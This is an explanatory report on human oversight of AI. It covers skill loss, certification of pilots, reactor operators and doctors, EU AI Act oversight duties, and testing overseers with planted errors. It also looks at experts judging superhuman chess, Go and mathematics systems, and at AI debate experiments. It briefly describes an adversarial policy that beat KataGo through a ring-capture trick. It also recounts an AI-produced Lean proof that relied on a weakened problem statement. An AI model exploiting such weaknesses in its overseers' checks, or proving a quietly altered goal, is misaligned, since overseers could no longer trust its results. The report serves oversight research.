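Some skill losses take longer to appear than most experiments last. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than ten years. By the time they lost the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

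Field studies also show how people perform when more is at stake than in the fractions experiments. The Polish doctors were examining patients, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, professional responsibility did not prevent it. But the cause is uncertain, and an experimenter could have resolved this by assigning some doctors to work without AI throughout.

Hospitals could combine both methods by introducing a system at randomly chosen sites, as the American veterans' hospitals did, and switching it off at those sites on random days, as the Polish centres did. Comparing AI-off days with the sites that never had the system would isolate the effect of exposure, and recording inspection times would help to show whether doctors were hurrying. The trial would have to be much larger than the Polish study, which had 795 and 648 examinations in its two groups. Detecting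 a fall from 28.4% to 25.4%, half the Polish drop, would take about 3,400 examinations in each group, before allowing for differences between doctors and sites.

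## What certification of operators has achieved, and whether it transfers to AI

Airlines and nuclear plants have employed people to catch rare failures for decades. They use recurrent training, meaning practice and testing at fixed intervals to keep a qualification valid, and medical boards have moved toward this approach too. Anyone who wants to license AI overseers will probably start by copying one of these programs.

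### How pilots, reactor operators and doctors stay qualified

American airline pilots need a separate rating for each type of aircraft they fly. Under federal rules, a captain has to pass a proficiency check every 12 months. Between these annual checks, the captain has to pass another one or complete an approved simulator course. The checks include emergencies that most pilots never face in service, such as an engine failure during take-off.

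The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators for a particular plant. A licence lasts six years, but the holder has to pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam at least every two years. Much of the operating test takes place on a simulator that reproduces the plant's own control room. Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who don't have to spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before they can operate the controls again.

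Certification is looser for doctors than for pilots. Most American doctors hold a certificate from a specialty board in addition to their state licence, and hospitals and insurers often insist on it. The American Board of Internal Medicine issued lifetime certificates until 1990. Doctors certified since then have had to pass an exam every ten years, though since 2022 they can instead answer 30 questions a quarter and see immediately whether they were right. The exam is a written test of knowledge, and nobody watches the doctor treat a patient. There is also no equivalent of the pilot's rating for one type of aircraft.

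### Evidence that certification improves outcomes

Medicine has the best evidence, because the end of lifetime certificates created a natural experiment. Gray and colleagues (JAMA, 2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. The requirement made no detectable difference to how often their patients were hospitalised for conditions that good outpatient care can often control. Spending grew slightly less for patients of the doctors who had to recertify, by an amount equal to 2.5% of the average cost. In the same year, Hayes and colleagues compared 105 primary care doctors at four veterans' medical centres on ten measures of quality. Doctors with time-limited certificates did no better on any measure than doctors with lifetime certificates.

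Exam scores do seem to reflect competence. In another JAMA study, from 2024, Gray and colleagues found that the seven-day death rate was about 8% lower for patients of newly trained hospital doctors who scored in the top quarter on the certification exam than for patients of those in the bottom quarter. Ratings by the doctors' own supervisors did not predict deaths. The link between scores and deaths is only a correlation, and it concerns the first exam rather than recertification. But the study suggests that employers should assess overseers' competence with a scored test instead of asking their managers.

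No study has compared licensed reactor operators with unlicensed ones, and probably none will. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear plants rebuilt their training around simulators of their own control rooms. Over the next two decades, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor to fewer than one. Plants also improved their equipment, maintenance and sharing of information during this period, so it is impossible to tell how much training contributed. A licence also does not guarantee that operators stay attentive. In 1987 the regulator ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

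In aviation, the strongest evidence is on simulator training rather than periodic checks. Hays, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) pooled 26 experiments and found that jet pilots trained in both a simulator and an aircraft generally performed better than those trained in an aircraft alone.

The checks look weaker. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that their periodic checks always include. When an emergency came up the way it does in a check, the pilots responded correctly and similarly. When it came up unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had practised responding to these emergencies many times but had rarely had to recognise one, because in checks they knew what the examiner was about to do.

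This result should worry anyone designing a test for AI overseers, whose job is mostly recognizing problems. If overseers know that the next ten outputs contain three errors, the test is easier than the job. Unpredictable practice may help. In a simulator experiment by Landman and colleagues (2018), pilots who trained on varied, unpredictable scenarios coped better with a new surprise than pilots who trained on a predictable sequence.

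### Conditions that make a licence meaningful

These regimes, especially the two that license people for a particular machine, depend on conditions that overseers of AI systems may not have.

**The system changes slowly.** A pilot's rating for the Boeing 747-400 stays useful because the aircraft handles much as it did ten years ago. By contrast, a six-year licence to oversee GPT-4, issued when OpenAI released the model in March 2023, would run until March 2029. In roughly the first half of that period, the length of the programming tasks that leading models could complete grew about 180-fold. Gaube and colleagues give shorter cycles from development to deployment as one reason it is hard to specify what overseers need to be able to do.

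When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, regulators decide how much extra training, called differences training, its pilots need. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a case where this went wrong. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Pilots with limited information and inadequate training struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Pilots of the previous 737 had needed only a short computer-based course, and no simulator time, to fly the MAX.

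If people in aviation can misjudge one change to one aircraft, employers will surely misjudge some of the many changes to their AI models. Differences training still seems worth copying. A certificate could name the model that the overseer trained on and require a short course on the differences when a new model arrives. Overseers would not have to requalify in the subject itself each time.

**Training draws on a catalogue of known failures.** Pilots train for engine failures and stalls because investigators have studied earlier accidents. Such catalogues grow slowly. In 2009 a commuter aircraft stalled and crashed near Buffalo. A few months later Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after its autopilot disconnected and the crew failed to recognise a stall. US airlines had until March 2019 to train their pilots to recover from full stalls. A ten-year delay would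 outlast several generations of AI models.

A catalogue for AI models would have to come from the developer's own testing and from errors that users report in the first weeks. The amended EU AI Act now requires developers to share some of this information. When one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original developer generally has to tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". This information would be more useful if it also reached the people who do the checking.

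**A realistic simulator exists.** Overseers are probably better off than pilots here. A flight simulator is an expensive imitation of an aircraft, but an employer can run the real AI model on last year's cases for very little money. The exercise is less realistic for AI agents, whose mistakes may depend on a live network and on how other people react.

**Examiners can score the answers.** An instructor who switches off a simulated engine knows the engine has failed. Some of the work that overseers review has equally reliable answers. Examiners can score a programmer's review against a known bug, a radiologist's against a later biopsy, and a mathematician's against formal verification, in which software checks a proof and accepts only valid steps. For work without an objective answer, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, the EDPS recommends giving operators criteria for a good decision.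 Criteria make the scoring more consistent, but experts who all apply them may still agree on a wrong answer.

**Examiners know more than the candidate.** A check pilot has usually flown the type for years. Examiners of AI overseers are unlikely to have comparable experience with a model that is four months old, and in some fields the model may know more than any available examiner. But examiners can test overseers by planting errors in a piece of work, because they know where those errors are even if they could not have produced the work or found the errors unaided. This method only tests for kinds of error that somebody has already recognised.

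A licence modelled on the reactor operator's, which qualifies a person on one system for six years, would not work for overseers of AI models. The parts that could transfer are the frequent tests, the use of real equipment and the rule that people who have not practised recently must work under supervision.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires competent human overseers. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the Act's duty to make staff literate in AI and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The Act calls a company that develops an AI system a provider and an organisation that uses one in its work a deployer.

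| Article | Who has to act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff | February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

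The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of what they do, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. The later one applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 4 used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Even then, companies did not have to measure what their employees knew, according to answers from the European Commission. The new text adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the regulation's preamble, strict obligations did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that companies do not need standardised courses or outside certification. It says they should still keep records of what they did, since a lack of literacy could count as a breach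 of their duty of care if someone suffers harm. It also recommends refresher training when systems change.

Article 14 is more specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as of 27 July 2026, a provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, bring it to a safe stop and "remain aware" of automation bias. The last requirement is weak, because Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

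Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, also doubt that courts can easily enforce a duty to raise awareness. They argue that by making providers responsible, the Act neglects causes of automation bias in the system's design and the setting where it is used. Deployers control many of these causes, such as workload and deadlines.

The second paragraph of Article 26 requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Omnibus did not change this wording. The duty is stricter than the one in Article 4, but it does not define how much competence is necessary or specify how to check it. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and a standard based on performance would naturally belong there.

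The rules also have gaps. The European Union's new regulation lets the Commission limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. High-risk systems already on the market before the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If replacing the underlying model doesn't count as a significant change, many overseers might not need any qualifications.

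The EDPS guidance is not binding and does not interpret the law, but it covers the content of training in much more detail. It recommends teaching operators how the system works, its limits and the tools they have for correcting it. They should also see a sample of its failures and learn how to respond to the most common ones. The guidance recommends telling them which kind of error to look out for, since a false fraud alarm annoys a customer while a missed cancer may kill a patient. For non-urgent work, it suggests having operators record their own decision before they see the system's, which also makes automation bias easier to detect.

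None of this includes a pass mark. The EDPS acknowledges the problem and calls for standard ways of measuring how well overseers perform. In a follow-up checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks organisations to clearly define and document their oversight and to support it with training. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful to companies preparing for the AI Act.

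### Proving training and proving ability

It is much easier for an employer to prove that an overseer took a course than to prove that the overseer can catch errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) builds a formal model on that difference. Bauer argues that Article 14 sets a standard of capability, but a regulator can observe only procedure, meaning that someone was appointed and trained. The ability to override a system is not visible in the system's output, and it decays precisely when the system is good. To show how poorly procedure indicates ability, Bauer cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

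Bauer's solution is for the seller of a human check to promise compensation if an error gets through. A promise like this can carry information because it costs more to a firm whose people miss errors than to one whose people catch them. But a client can only collect by proving that the check failed, so the promise has to be larger than the loss:

smallest adequate promise = v / θ, where θ = θ₀ × (1 − ξκ)

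Here v is the value at stake and θ is the chance that the client can establish the failure. That chance starts at θ₀ and falls if the system that did the work and the system that verifies it rely on the same underlying model (ξ) and so make the same mistakes (κ). With invented numbers, if θ₀ is 50% and the shared-model term ξκ is 0.4, then θ is 30% and the firm has to promise 3.3 times the value at stake. The firm needs enough money to pay that sum and a court willing to enforce it, but many courts will not enforce a sum so far above the actual loss.

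Most of the paper is about that last obstacle, the highest penalty that courts will enforce. It does not model how training affects an overseer's ability. Bauer calibrated the figures from legal sources instead of estimating them from cases, and knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to enforce a larger penalty. The paper discloses that Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm.

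The distinction between procedure and ability is sound, but Bauer goes too far in claiming that a provider can certify the ability only through a liability promise. A test can measure the ability directly if the examiner knows which outputs are wrong. A liability promise also works slowly for rare errors, because it may be years before anyone has to pay.

Records of ordinary work cannot replace such a test. The EDPS describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure could reflect either deference or justified trust, as could the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts.

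### Certificates on the market

Professional bodies already sell qualifications in AI governance. The best known is probably the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions on how AI works, which laws apply to it and how organisations should manage its development and use. ISACA, an association of auditors, offers a certificate in auditing AI to people who hold an audit qualification. Short AI literacy courses often issue a certificate for attending or for taking a quiz at the end.

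These may be good tests of what they cover, and someone who writes a company's oversight policy should know the law. But a multiple-choice exam on governance does not test whether candidates can find the wrong dose in a discharge summary, and no published study seems to link any of these certificates to error detection. The closest evidence is the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors.

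It would not be difficult to test whether a certification course helps people catch AI errors. A certifying body could give a few hundred candidates one set of real AI outputs with known errors before the course and a different set afterwards, and compare their results with those of a group who take the course later. If certificate holders catch no more errors, or catch more only because they flag everything, employers should know that before they rely on the certificate as evidence of competence.

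Even a good certificate would not help overseers whose employers don't give them the time, clear guidelines and authority to override the system. Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and unclear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

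### Testing with planted errors

As an alternative to occasional exams, airports can use software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a fictional weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag at unpredictable moments. The screener then learns whether they caught it. This method tests people on their own equipment during ordinary work, which avoids the main weakness of the pilots' checks. European airport security rules require screeners to recertify at least every three years and complete at least six hours of recurrent training every six months. Work with planted images can count towards those hours if the library contains at least 6,000 images.

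The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for AI oversight but gives no figures on whether it improves detection. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues had volunteers search simulated luggage for weapons in a laboratory study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Regular short bursts of practice, in which weapons were frequent and volunteers got full feedback, kept them willing to report weapons during the long stretches when weapons were rare. This suggests that planted errors can counter the drift in an overseer's threshold for reporting errors. However, the volunteers were not professional screeners, and the experiment could not show whether the benefit would last through months of real work.

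Evidence from drug testing also shows why the planted errors should be secret. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) sent 13 American laboratories urine samples of known content, disguised as samples from patients. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. They had done considerably better on samples they knew were tests. Overseers who can recognise a test item will probably take more care with it too, so their employer will overestimate how well they do on ordinary work.

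Regular testing on one task also provides little evidence of how well operators do the rest of the job. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners there had been tested with planted X-ray images for years. Some of the items were hidden on the investigators' bodies, so X-raying their bags could not have revealed them.

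An employer who wanted to do this with an AI system would collect real mistakes the current model has made and insert them into the overseer's normal queue. Software would have to hold back every planted error the overseer approved, so that no patient received the wrong drug because of a test. It would also have to record how often the overseer rejected correct work.

The number of planted errors limits what the employer can learn about one person. An overseer who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. With 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. At five planted errors a week, reaching 50 takes ten weeks, by which time the employer may be about to replace the model. The employer can assess a team sooner, because twenty overseers with five planted errors each would yield 100 results in the first week, enough for a reasonable estimate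 of the team's overall catch rate.

An employer can retest its overseers when it adopts a new model, as airlines retest pilots for a new type of aircraft. Before the switch, the employer runs the new model on old cases whose answers are known and collects its mistakes. After the switch, it plants those mistakes in the work the team reviews and compares the team's catch rate with the rate under the old model. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% would take about 80 planted errors under each model. If the rate falls, a second person could check the work until it recovers, just as reactor operators who have been away from the controls work under supervision when they return.

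## Experts and machines that outperform them in chess, Go and mathematics

Testing overseers is hard when the AI model knows more than the examiner. Chess and Go programs surpassed the best human players years ago, and in 2026 AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These fields show what experts can still do when machines outperform them.

An expert may be able to learn from a stronger machine, catch up with it or check its work without being able to do the other two. Chess and Go professionals have learned from programs that remain far stronger than they are. Mathematicians have verified proofs that they had failed to find.

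### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess players usually learn from a computer by asking it to evaluate their moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They then tested whether grandmasters could learn these ideas.

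AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a weighted sum of these numbers can measure how strongly a position shows a particular concept. To find the weights, they used the way the program chooses a move, which is to explore many possible continuations and settle on one. They compared the chosen continuation with worse ones and required that

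v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for a worse continuation. The inequality requires the chosen continuation to show at least as much of the concept as the worse one at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists of weights that meet these conditions, the method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which sets most weights to zero and keeps the concept simple.

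The researchers kept a concept found this way only if an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves could learn it from a few example positions and apply it to new ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27% of the remainder, which did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than they fitted games between human grandmasters.

Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no explanation in words, and afterward tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

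| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

The study tested only four grandmasters, and each studied different concepts. It had no comparison group that took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles in the second test or from having learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. It did not test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas months later.

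The puzzles also show why a strong player may be unable to check a stronger machine. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop somewhere else, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. An overseer who judged the first bishop move by ordinary principles might well have rejected it as a waste of time.

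The knowledge that makes a program strong may be the hardest to translate into human terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%.

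### When human help stopped adding strength

For a while, people could improve on the play of chess engines stronger than themselves. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), teams of humans and engines outperformed both the best humans and the best engines in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Players said they could recognise when their own judgement was better than the engine's.

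The advantage of teams in freestyle chess tournaments over engines playing alone depended on the measure used. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis, used a later engine to evaluate 850 performances from those tournaments and 849 by engines alone. The teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's top choices. They did slightly worse than the engines when performances were ranked by average error, although many of the engines had more time to calculate.

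No controlled match seems to have established when humans stopped improving the play of chess engines. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reports that some commentators thought humans no longer added anything at 90 minutes a game but still did at a day per move. A person with little time to investigate may only introduce mistakes by changing the engine's move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so any human contribution would hardly show in the results.

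Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, distinguish two ways of judging such a team:

augmentation = team's performance − human's performance alone

synergy = team's performance − performance of the better partner alone

A beginner plays much better with an engine than without one (high augmentation), even if the team plays worse than the engine would alone (negative synergy). As the engine's lead over the human grows, the human has fewer chances to improve its moves but can still make them worse, so synergy can become negative.

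An overseer can start to do more harm than good as a machine improves, even if the overseer gets no worse. Suppose an overseer corrects half of a machine's wrong decisions but also replaces 3% of its right decisions with wrong ones. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, then in 1,000 decisions the overseer corrects 50 errors and introduces 27, a net gain of 23 right decisions. If the machine improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the same overseer corrects 10 errors and introduces about 29, a net loss of 19. The overseer makes the results worse once the machine's error rate falls below about 5.7%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so an overseer who steps in only to prevent disasters could still be useful.

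Engines also changed which skills win chess games. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the results of 112 players in ordinary tournaments, tournaments where they could consult engines, and tournaments where engines played alone after people had chosen and tuned them. In ordinary games, an Elo rating about 180 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. Once engines were involved, the player's rating hardly mattered, but their record in earlier games with engines did matter. In the tournaments where players consulted engines, that record was unrelated to ordinary chess skill.

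Because everyone in those tournaments had an engine, the study cannot show that any player did better than the engine would have alone. Part of the players' skill may have been knowing when not to overrule the engine.

Chess knowledge probably stopped helping because the engines were so much stronger than the players. The players' average rating was just above 1,800, about that of a good club player, while the engines averaged 3,155. Even Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, the highest rating any human has reached, is far below that, although the two scales are only roughly comparable. Senior radiology residents, whose knowledge protected them well from misleading AI estimates, could see for themselves that an estimate was wrong, but a club player can rarely see that about an engine's move.

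*Modeling the Centaur* suggests that synergy between humans and engines is still possible in principle. Its experiments paired an engine with a program that imitates human players. A third network was trained to recognise which of the two had the better move, and it did this better than a chess expert. So even if a human player has something to contribute, a human may not be the best judge of when to use it.

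### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go offers the most extensive evidence that experts can learn from a superhuman machine. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. The study measured the quality of the player's decision by the difference between the two estimates, with a smaller difference meaning a better decision.

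Professional players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that were new for the situation, and these moves became associated with better decisions. This suggests that the programs encouraged players to depart from traditional patterns. But some players may have been copying, since a player could find a new move by consulting a program at home, and a memorised move scores well when a similar program evaluates it.

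In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed 749,190 professional moves from before and after the public release of a superhuman Go program. Move quality improved most early in the game, when memorised sequences are most useful, and young players improved more than older ones. Players also made fewer and smaller errors.

None of this closed the gap. When Lee retired in 2019, he described AI as "an entity that cannot be defeated".

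Professionals also could not reliably check AlphaGo's moves by looking at them. The 37th move of its second game against Lee surprised him and the commentators, some of whom wondered whether it was a mistake, and a human overseer with a veto might have blocked it. The move turned out to be exceptionally strong, and Schut and colleagues give it as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines had.

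People can sometimes catch a superhuman program's mistakes if they know what to look for. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which worked because KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

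Pelrine won through overseer literacy, since he was weaker than the machine at Go overall but knew one way it fails. The example is encouraging for training, with two reservations. A specially trained program had to find the weakness, which professionals had missed despite studying such programs for years. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested several defences and found that new attacks could still defeat them, so fixing one weakness does not remove the need to look for others.

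### Mathematicians reading AI proofs

Unlike a chess engine's move, a mathematical proof is supposed to come with all the reasons a person needs to verify it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that.

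The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified and simplified the proof. Simplifying a proof is better evidence of understanding than approving it, because a reader can approve an argument after skimming a difficult step but can hardly shorten it without knowing what that step does. The mathematicians had to confirm that the proposed arrangements of points existed and contained enough pairs, but they did not have to discover the arrangements, which experts had failed to do for 80 years.

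In February 2026, a team of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge that gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove ten minor results that the team had proved but not yet released. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model seemed to prove five and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of these. The organisers found the answers difficult to check, even with their own proofs for comparison. Some answers overstated a published result they cited, or had a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. The team planned to hire anonymous reviewers for the next round.

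Mathematicians also have to change how they read proofs. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao said that bad mathematicians could once be recognized by their bad writing, but "AI has broken that signal". In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich said that models have subtle and correct ideas but also make basic errors that nobody with mathematical training would make. A reviewer who skims the easy parts of a colleague's proof therefore cannot safely do the same with an AI proof.

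Checking can be easier when it happens during the work. Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT on a problem from 1983 about whether a popular optimisation method always settles on the best answer. He had tried the problem several times before. ChatGPT repeatedly produced incorrect proofs, and Ryu kept the correct parts and fed them back to it. Quanta Magazine reports that he proved a simplified version in about 12 hours over three days and the full result a few days later.

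Experts can also learn from some AI proofs. Ravi Vakil of Stanford said that he and his colleagues could follow one such proof line by line, and that it revealed a structure that suggested how to prove a much more general result.

Some AI-generated proofs are nearly unreadable even to a specialist. *Even more on AI and math*, a blog post by a theoretical computer scientist, describes a problem that the author had posed publicly in 2015 and couldn't solve. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague who does not work in that area, got a proof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the first attempt, in about an hour. The proof was more than seven pages long, and the author had trouble seeing the intuition behind it or keeping track of the notation. The author and O'Donnell had the AI look for faults, partly by checking many examples, and it found none.

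The author still decided that proving the result again would be easier than understanding the AI's proof. The new proof took two pages and established something slightly stronger. It confirms the result even if the AI's version has a flaw that everyone missed, but finding it took long enough to delay the author's other work. Knowing in advance which answer was right helped, and the author doubts that the proof would have been possible without years spent proving related results. Young researchers who can get such proofs from an AI may never acquire that experience.

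### What a proof checker leaves to people

In formal verification, a person or an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and software checks it line by line in place of a human reader. Tao told Live Science that requiring AI systems to work this way would in principle solve "most of the problem" of convincing but incorrect proofs.

In November 2026, an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) explains that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis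 Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof-checking software Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

A certificate from Lean shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wrote Erdős's problem in Lean but forgot to require that the points be in different places. A "disproof" could then put 50 points in one spot and 50 in another one unit away, which gives 2,500 pairs one unit apart from 100 points. Lean would accept this proof because it is correct for the statement as written, but it wouldn't settle Erdős's problem.

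Something similar happened in late 2025, when an AI system from the company Harmonic produced a valid Lean proof for another Erdős problem, number 124. Mathematicians soon noticed that the problem statement it had used left out a condition, which made the problem much easier than the original.

Checkers also have to read the definitions behind the statement and confirm that the proof relies on no unusual assumptions. Lean's standard library defines a number divided by zero as zero, for example, so a carelessly written statement can be true for an irrelevant reason. The material to check is usually much shorter than the proof. Checking it requires subject knowledge and some fluency in Lean, both of which people can learn.

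The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, and mathematicians disagree about how much that matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London points out that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. The 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, upset people, but the theorem is now in textbooks. However, someone who knows that a theorem is true without understanding its proof will find it harder to judge whether the same method would work on another problem, or to notice that a formal statement looks suspiciously easy to prove.

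### Fields where nobody can keep score

Chess, Go and mathematics are unusually favourable to overseers because a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, whatever anyone thinks of the moves, and a formal proof either passes or fails. But experts usually need another program to judge a single move by a top engine, except in chess endings with up to seven pieces, which computers have solved completely. Readers still have to check proofs written in ordinary language.

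Reliable scores also make it safer to learn from a machine. The grandmasters could trust AlphaZero's solutions because its results showed how well it played. A lawyer who studied an AI system's contract advice in the same way might absorb its mistakes along with its insights, because most contracts never reach court and nobody finds out which clauses would have failed.

In many fields, work is harder to check than a chess game but easier to check than a contract. Biopsies can show whether a radiologist read a scan correctly, but the results may take weeks. Software tests return results quickly but, like a formal statement, cover only what someone thought to specify.

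Employers can also ask for work in a form that is easier to check. An AI system that writes a financial report could supply the code for each calculation and the source of each figure. Software could then rerun the calculations and compare the figures with their sources, so the overseer could concentrate on whether the conclusions follow.

There may be no independent score for that final judgement. In that case, if the system improved so much that the overseer's overrides did more harm than good, neither the overseer nor the employer could tell.

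## Experiments on people judging the work of strong models

Researchers can measure whether people's overrides help or harm by using tasks with known answers. They give the same items to people and to a model, then count how often the people are right where the model is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that count, because people who are right only when the model is right cannot correct its mistakes.

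### Debates, critiques and convincing mistakes

These experiments grew out of proposals to have AI systems help people judge other AI systems. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between two models, with a person as the judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In one of the first tests with human judges, Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, but the arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

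Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about long stories. Judges who had not read the story chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

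Some of this success may have come from judges seeing quotations from the hidden text. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *Human-AI Complementarity* and concluded that debate does little for judges who have the same information as the debaters. Many overseers are in that position. For example, a lawyer checking an AI-drafted contract has the same documents as the model, and may lack only the skill to see the problem.

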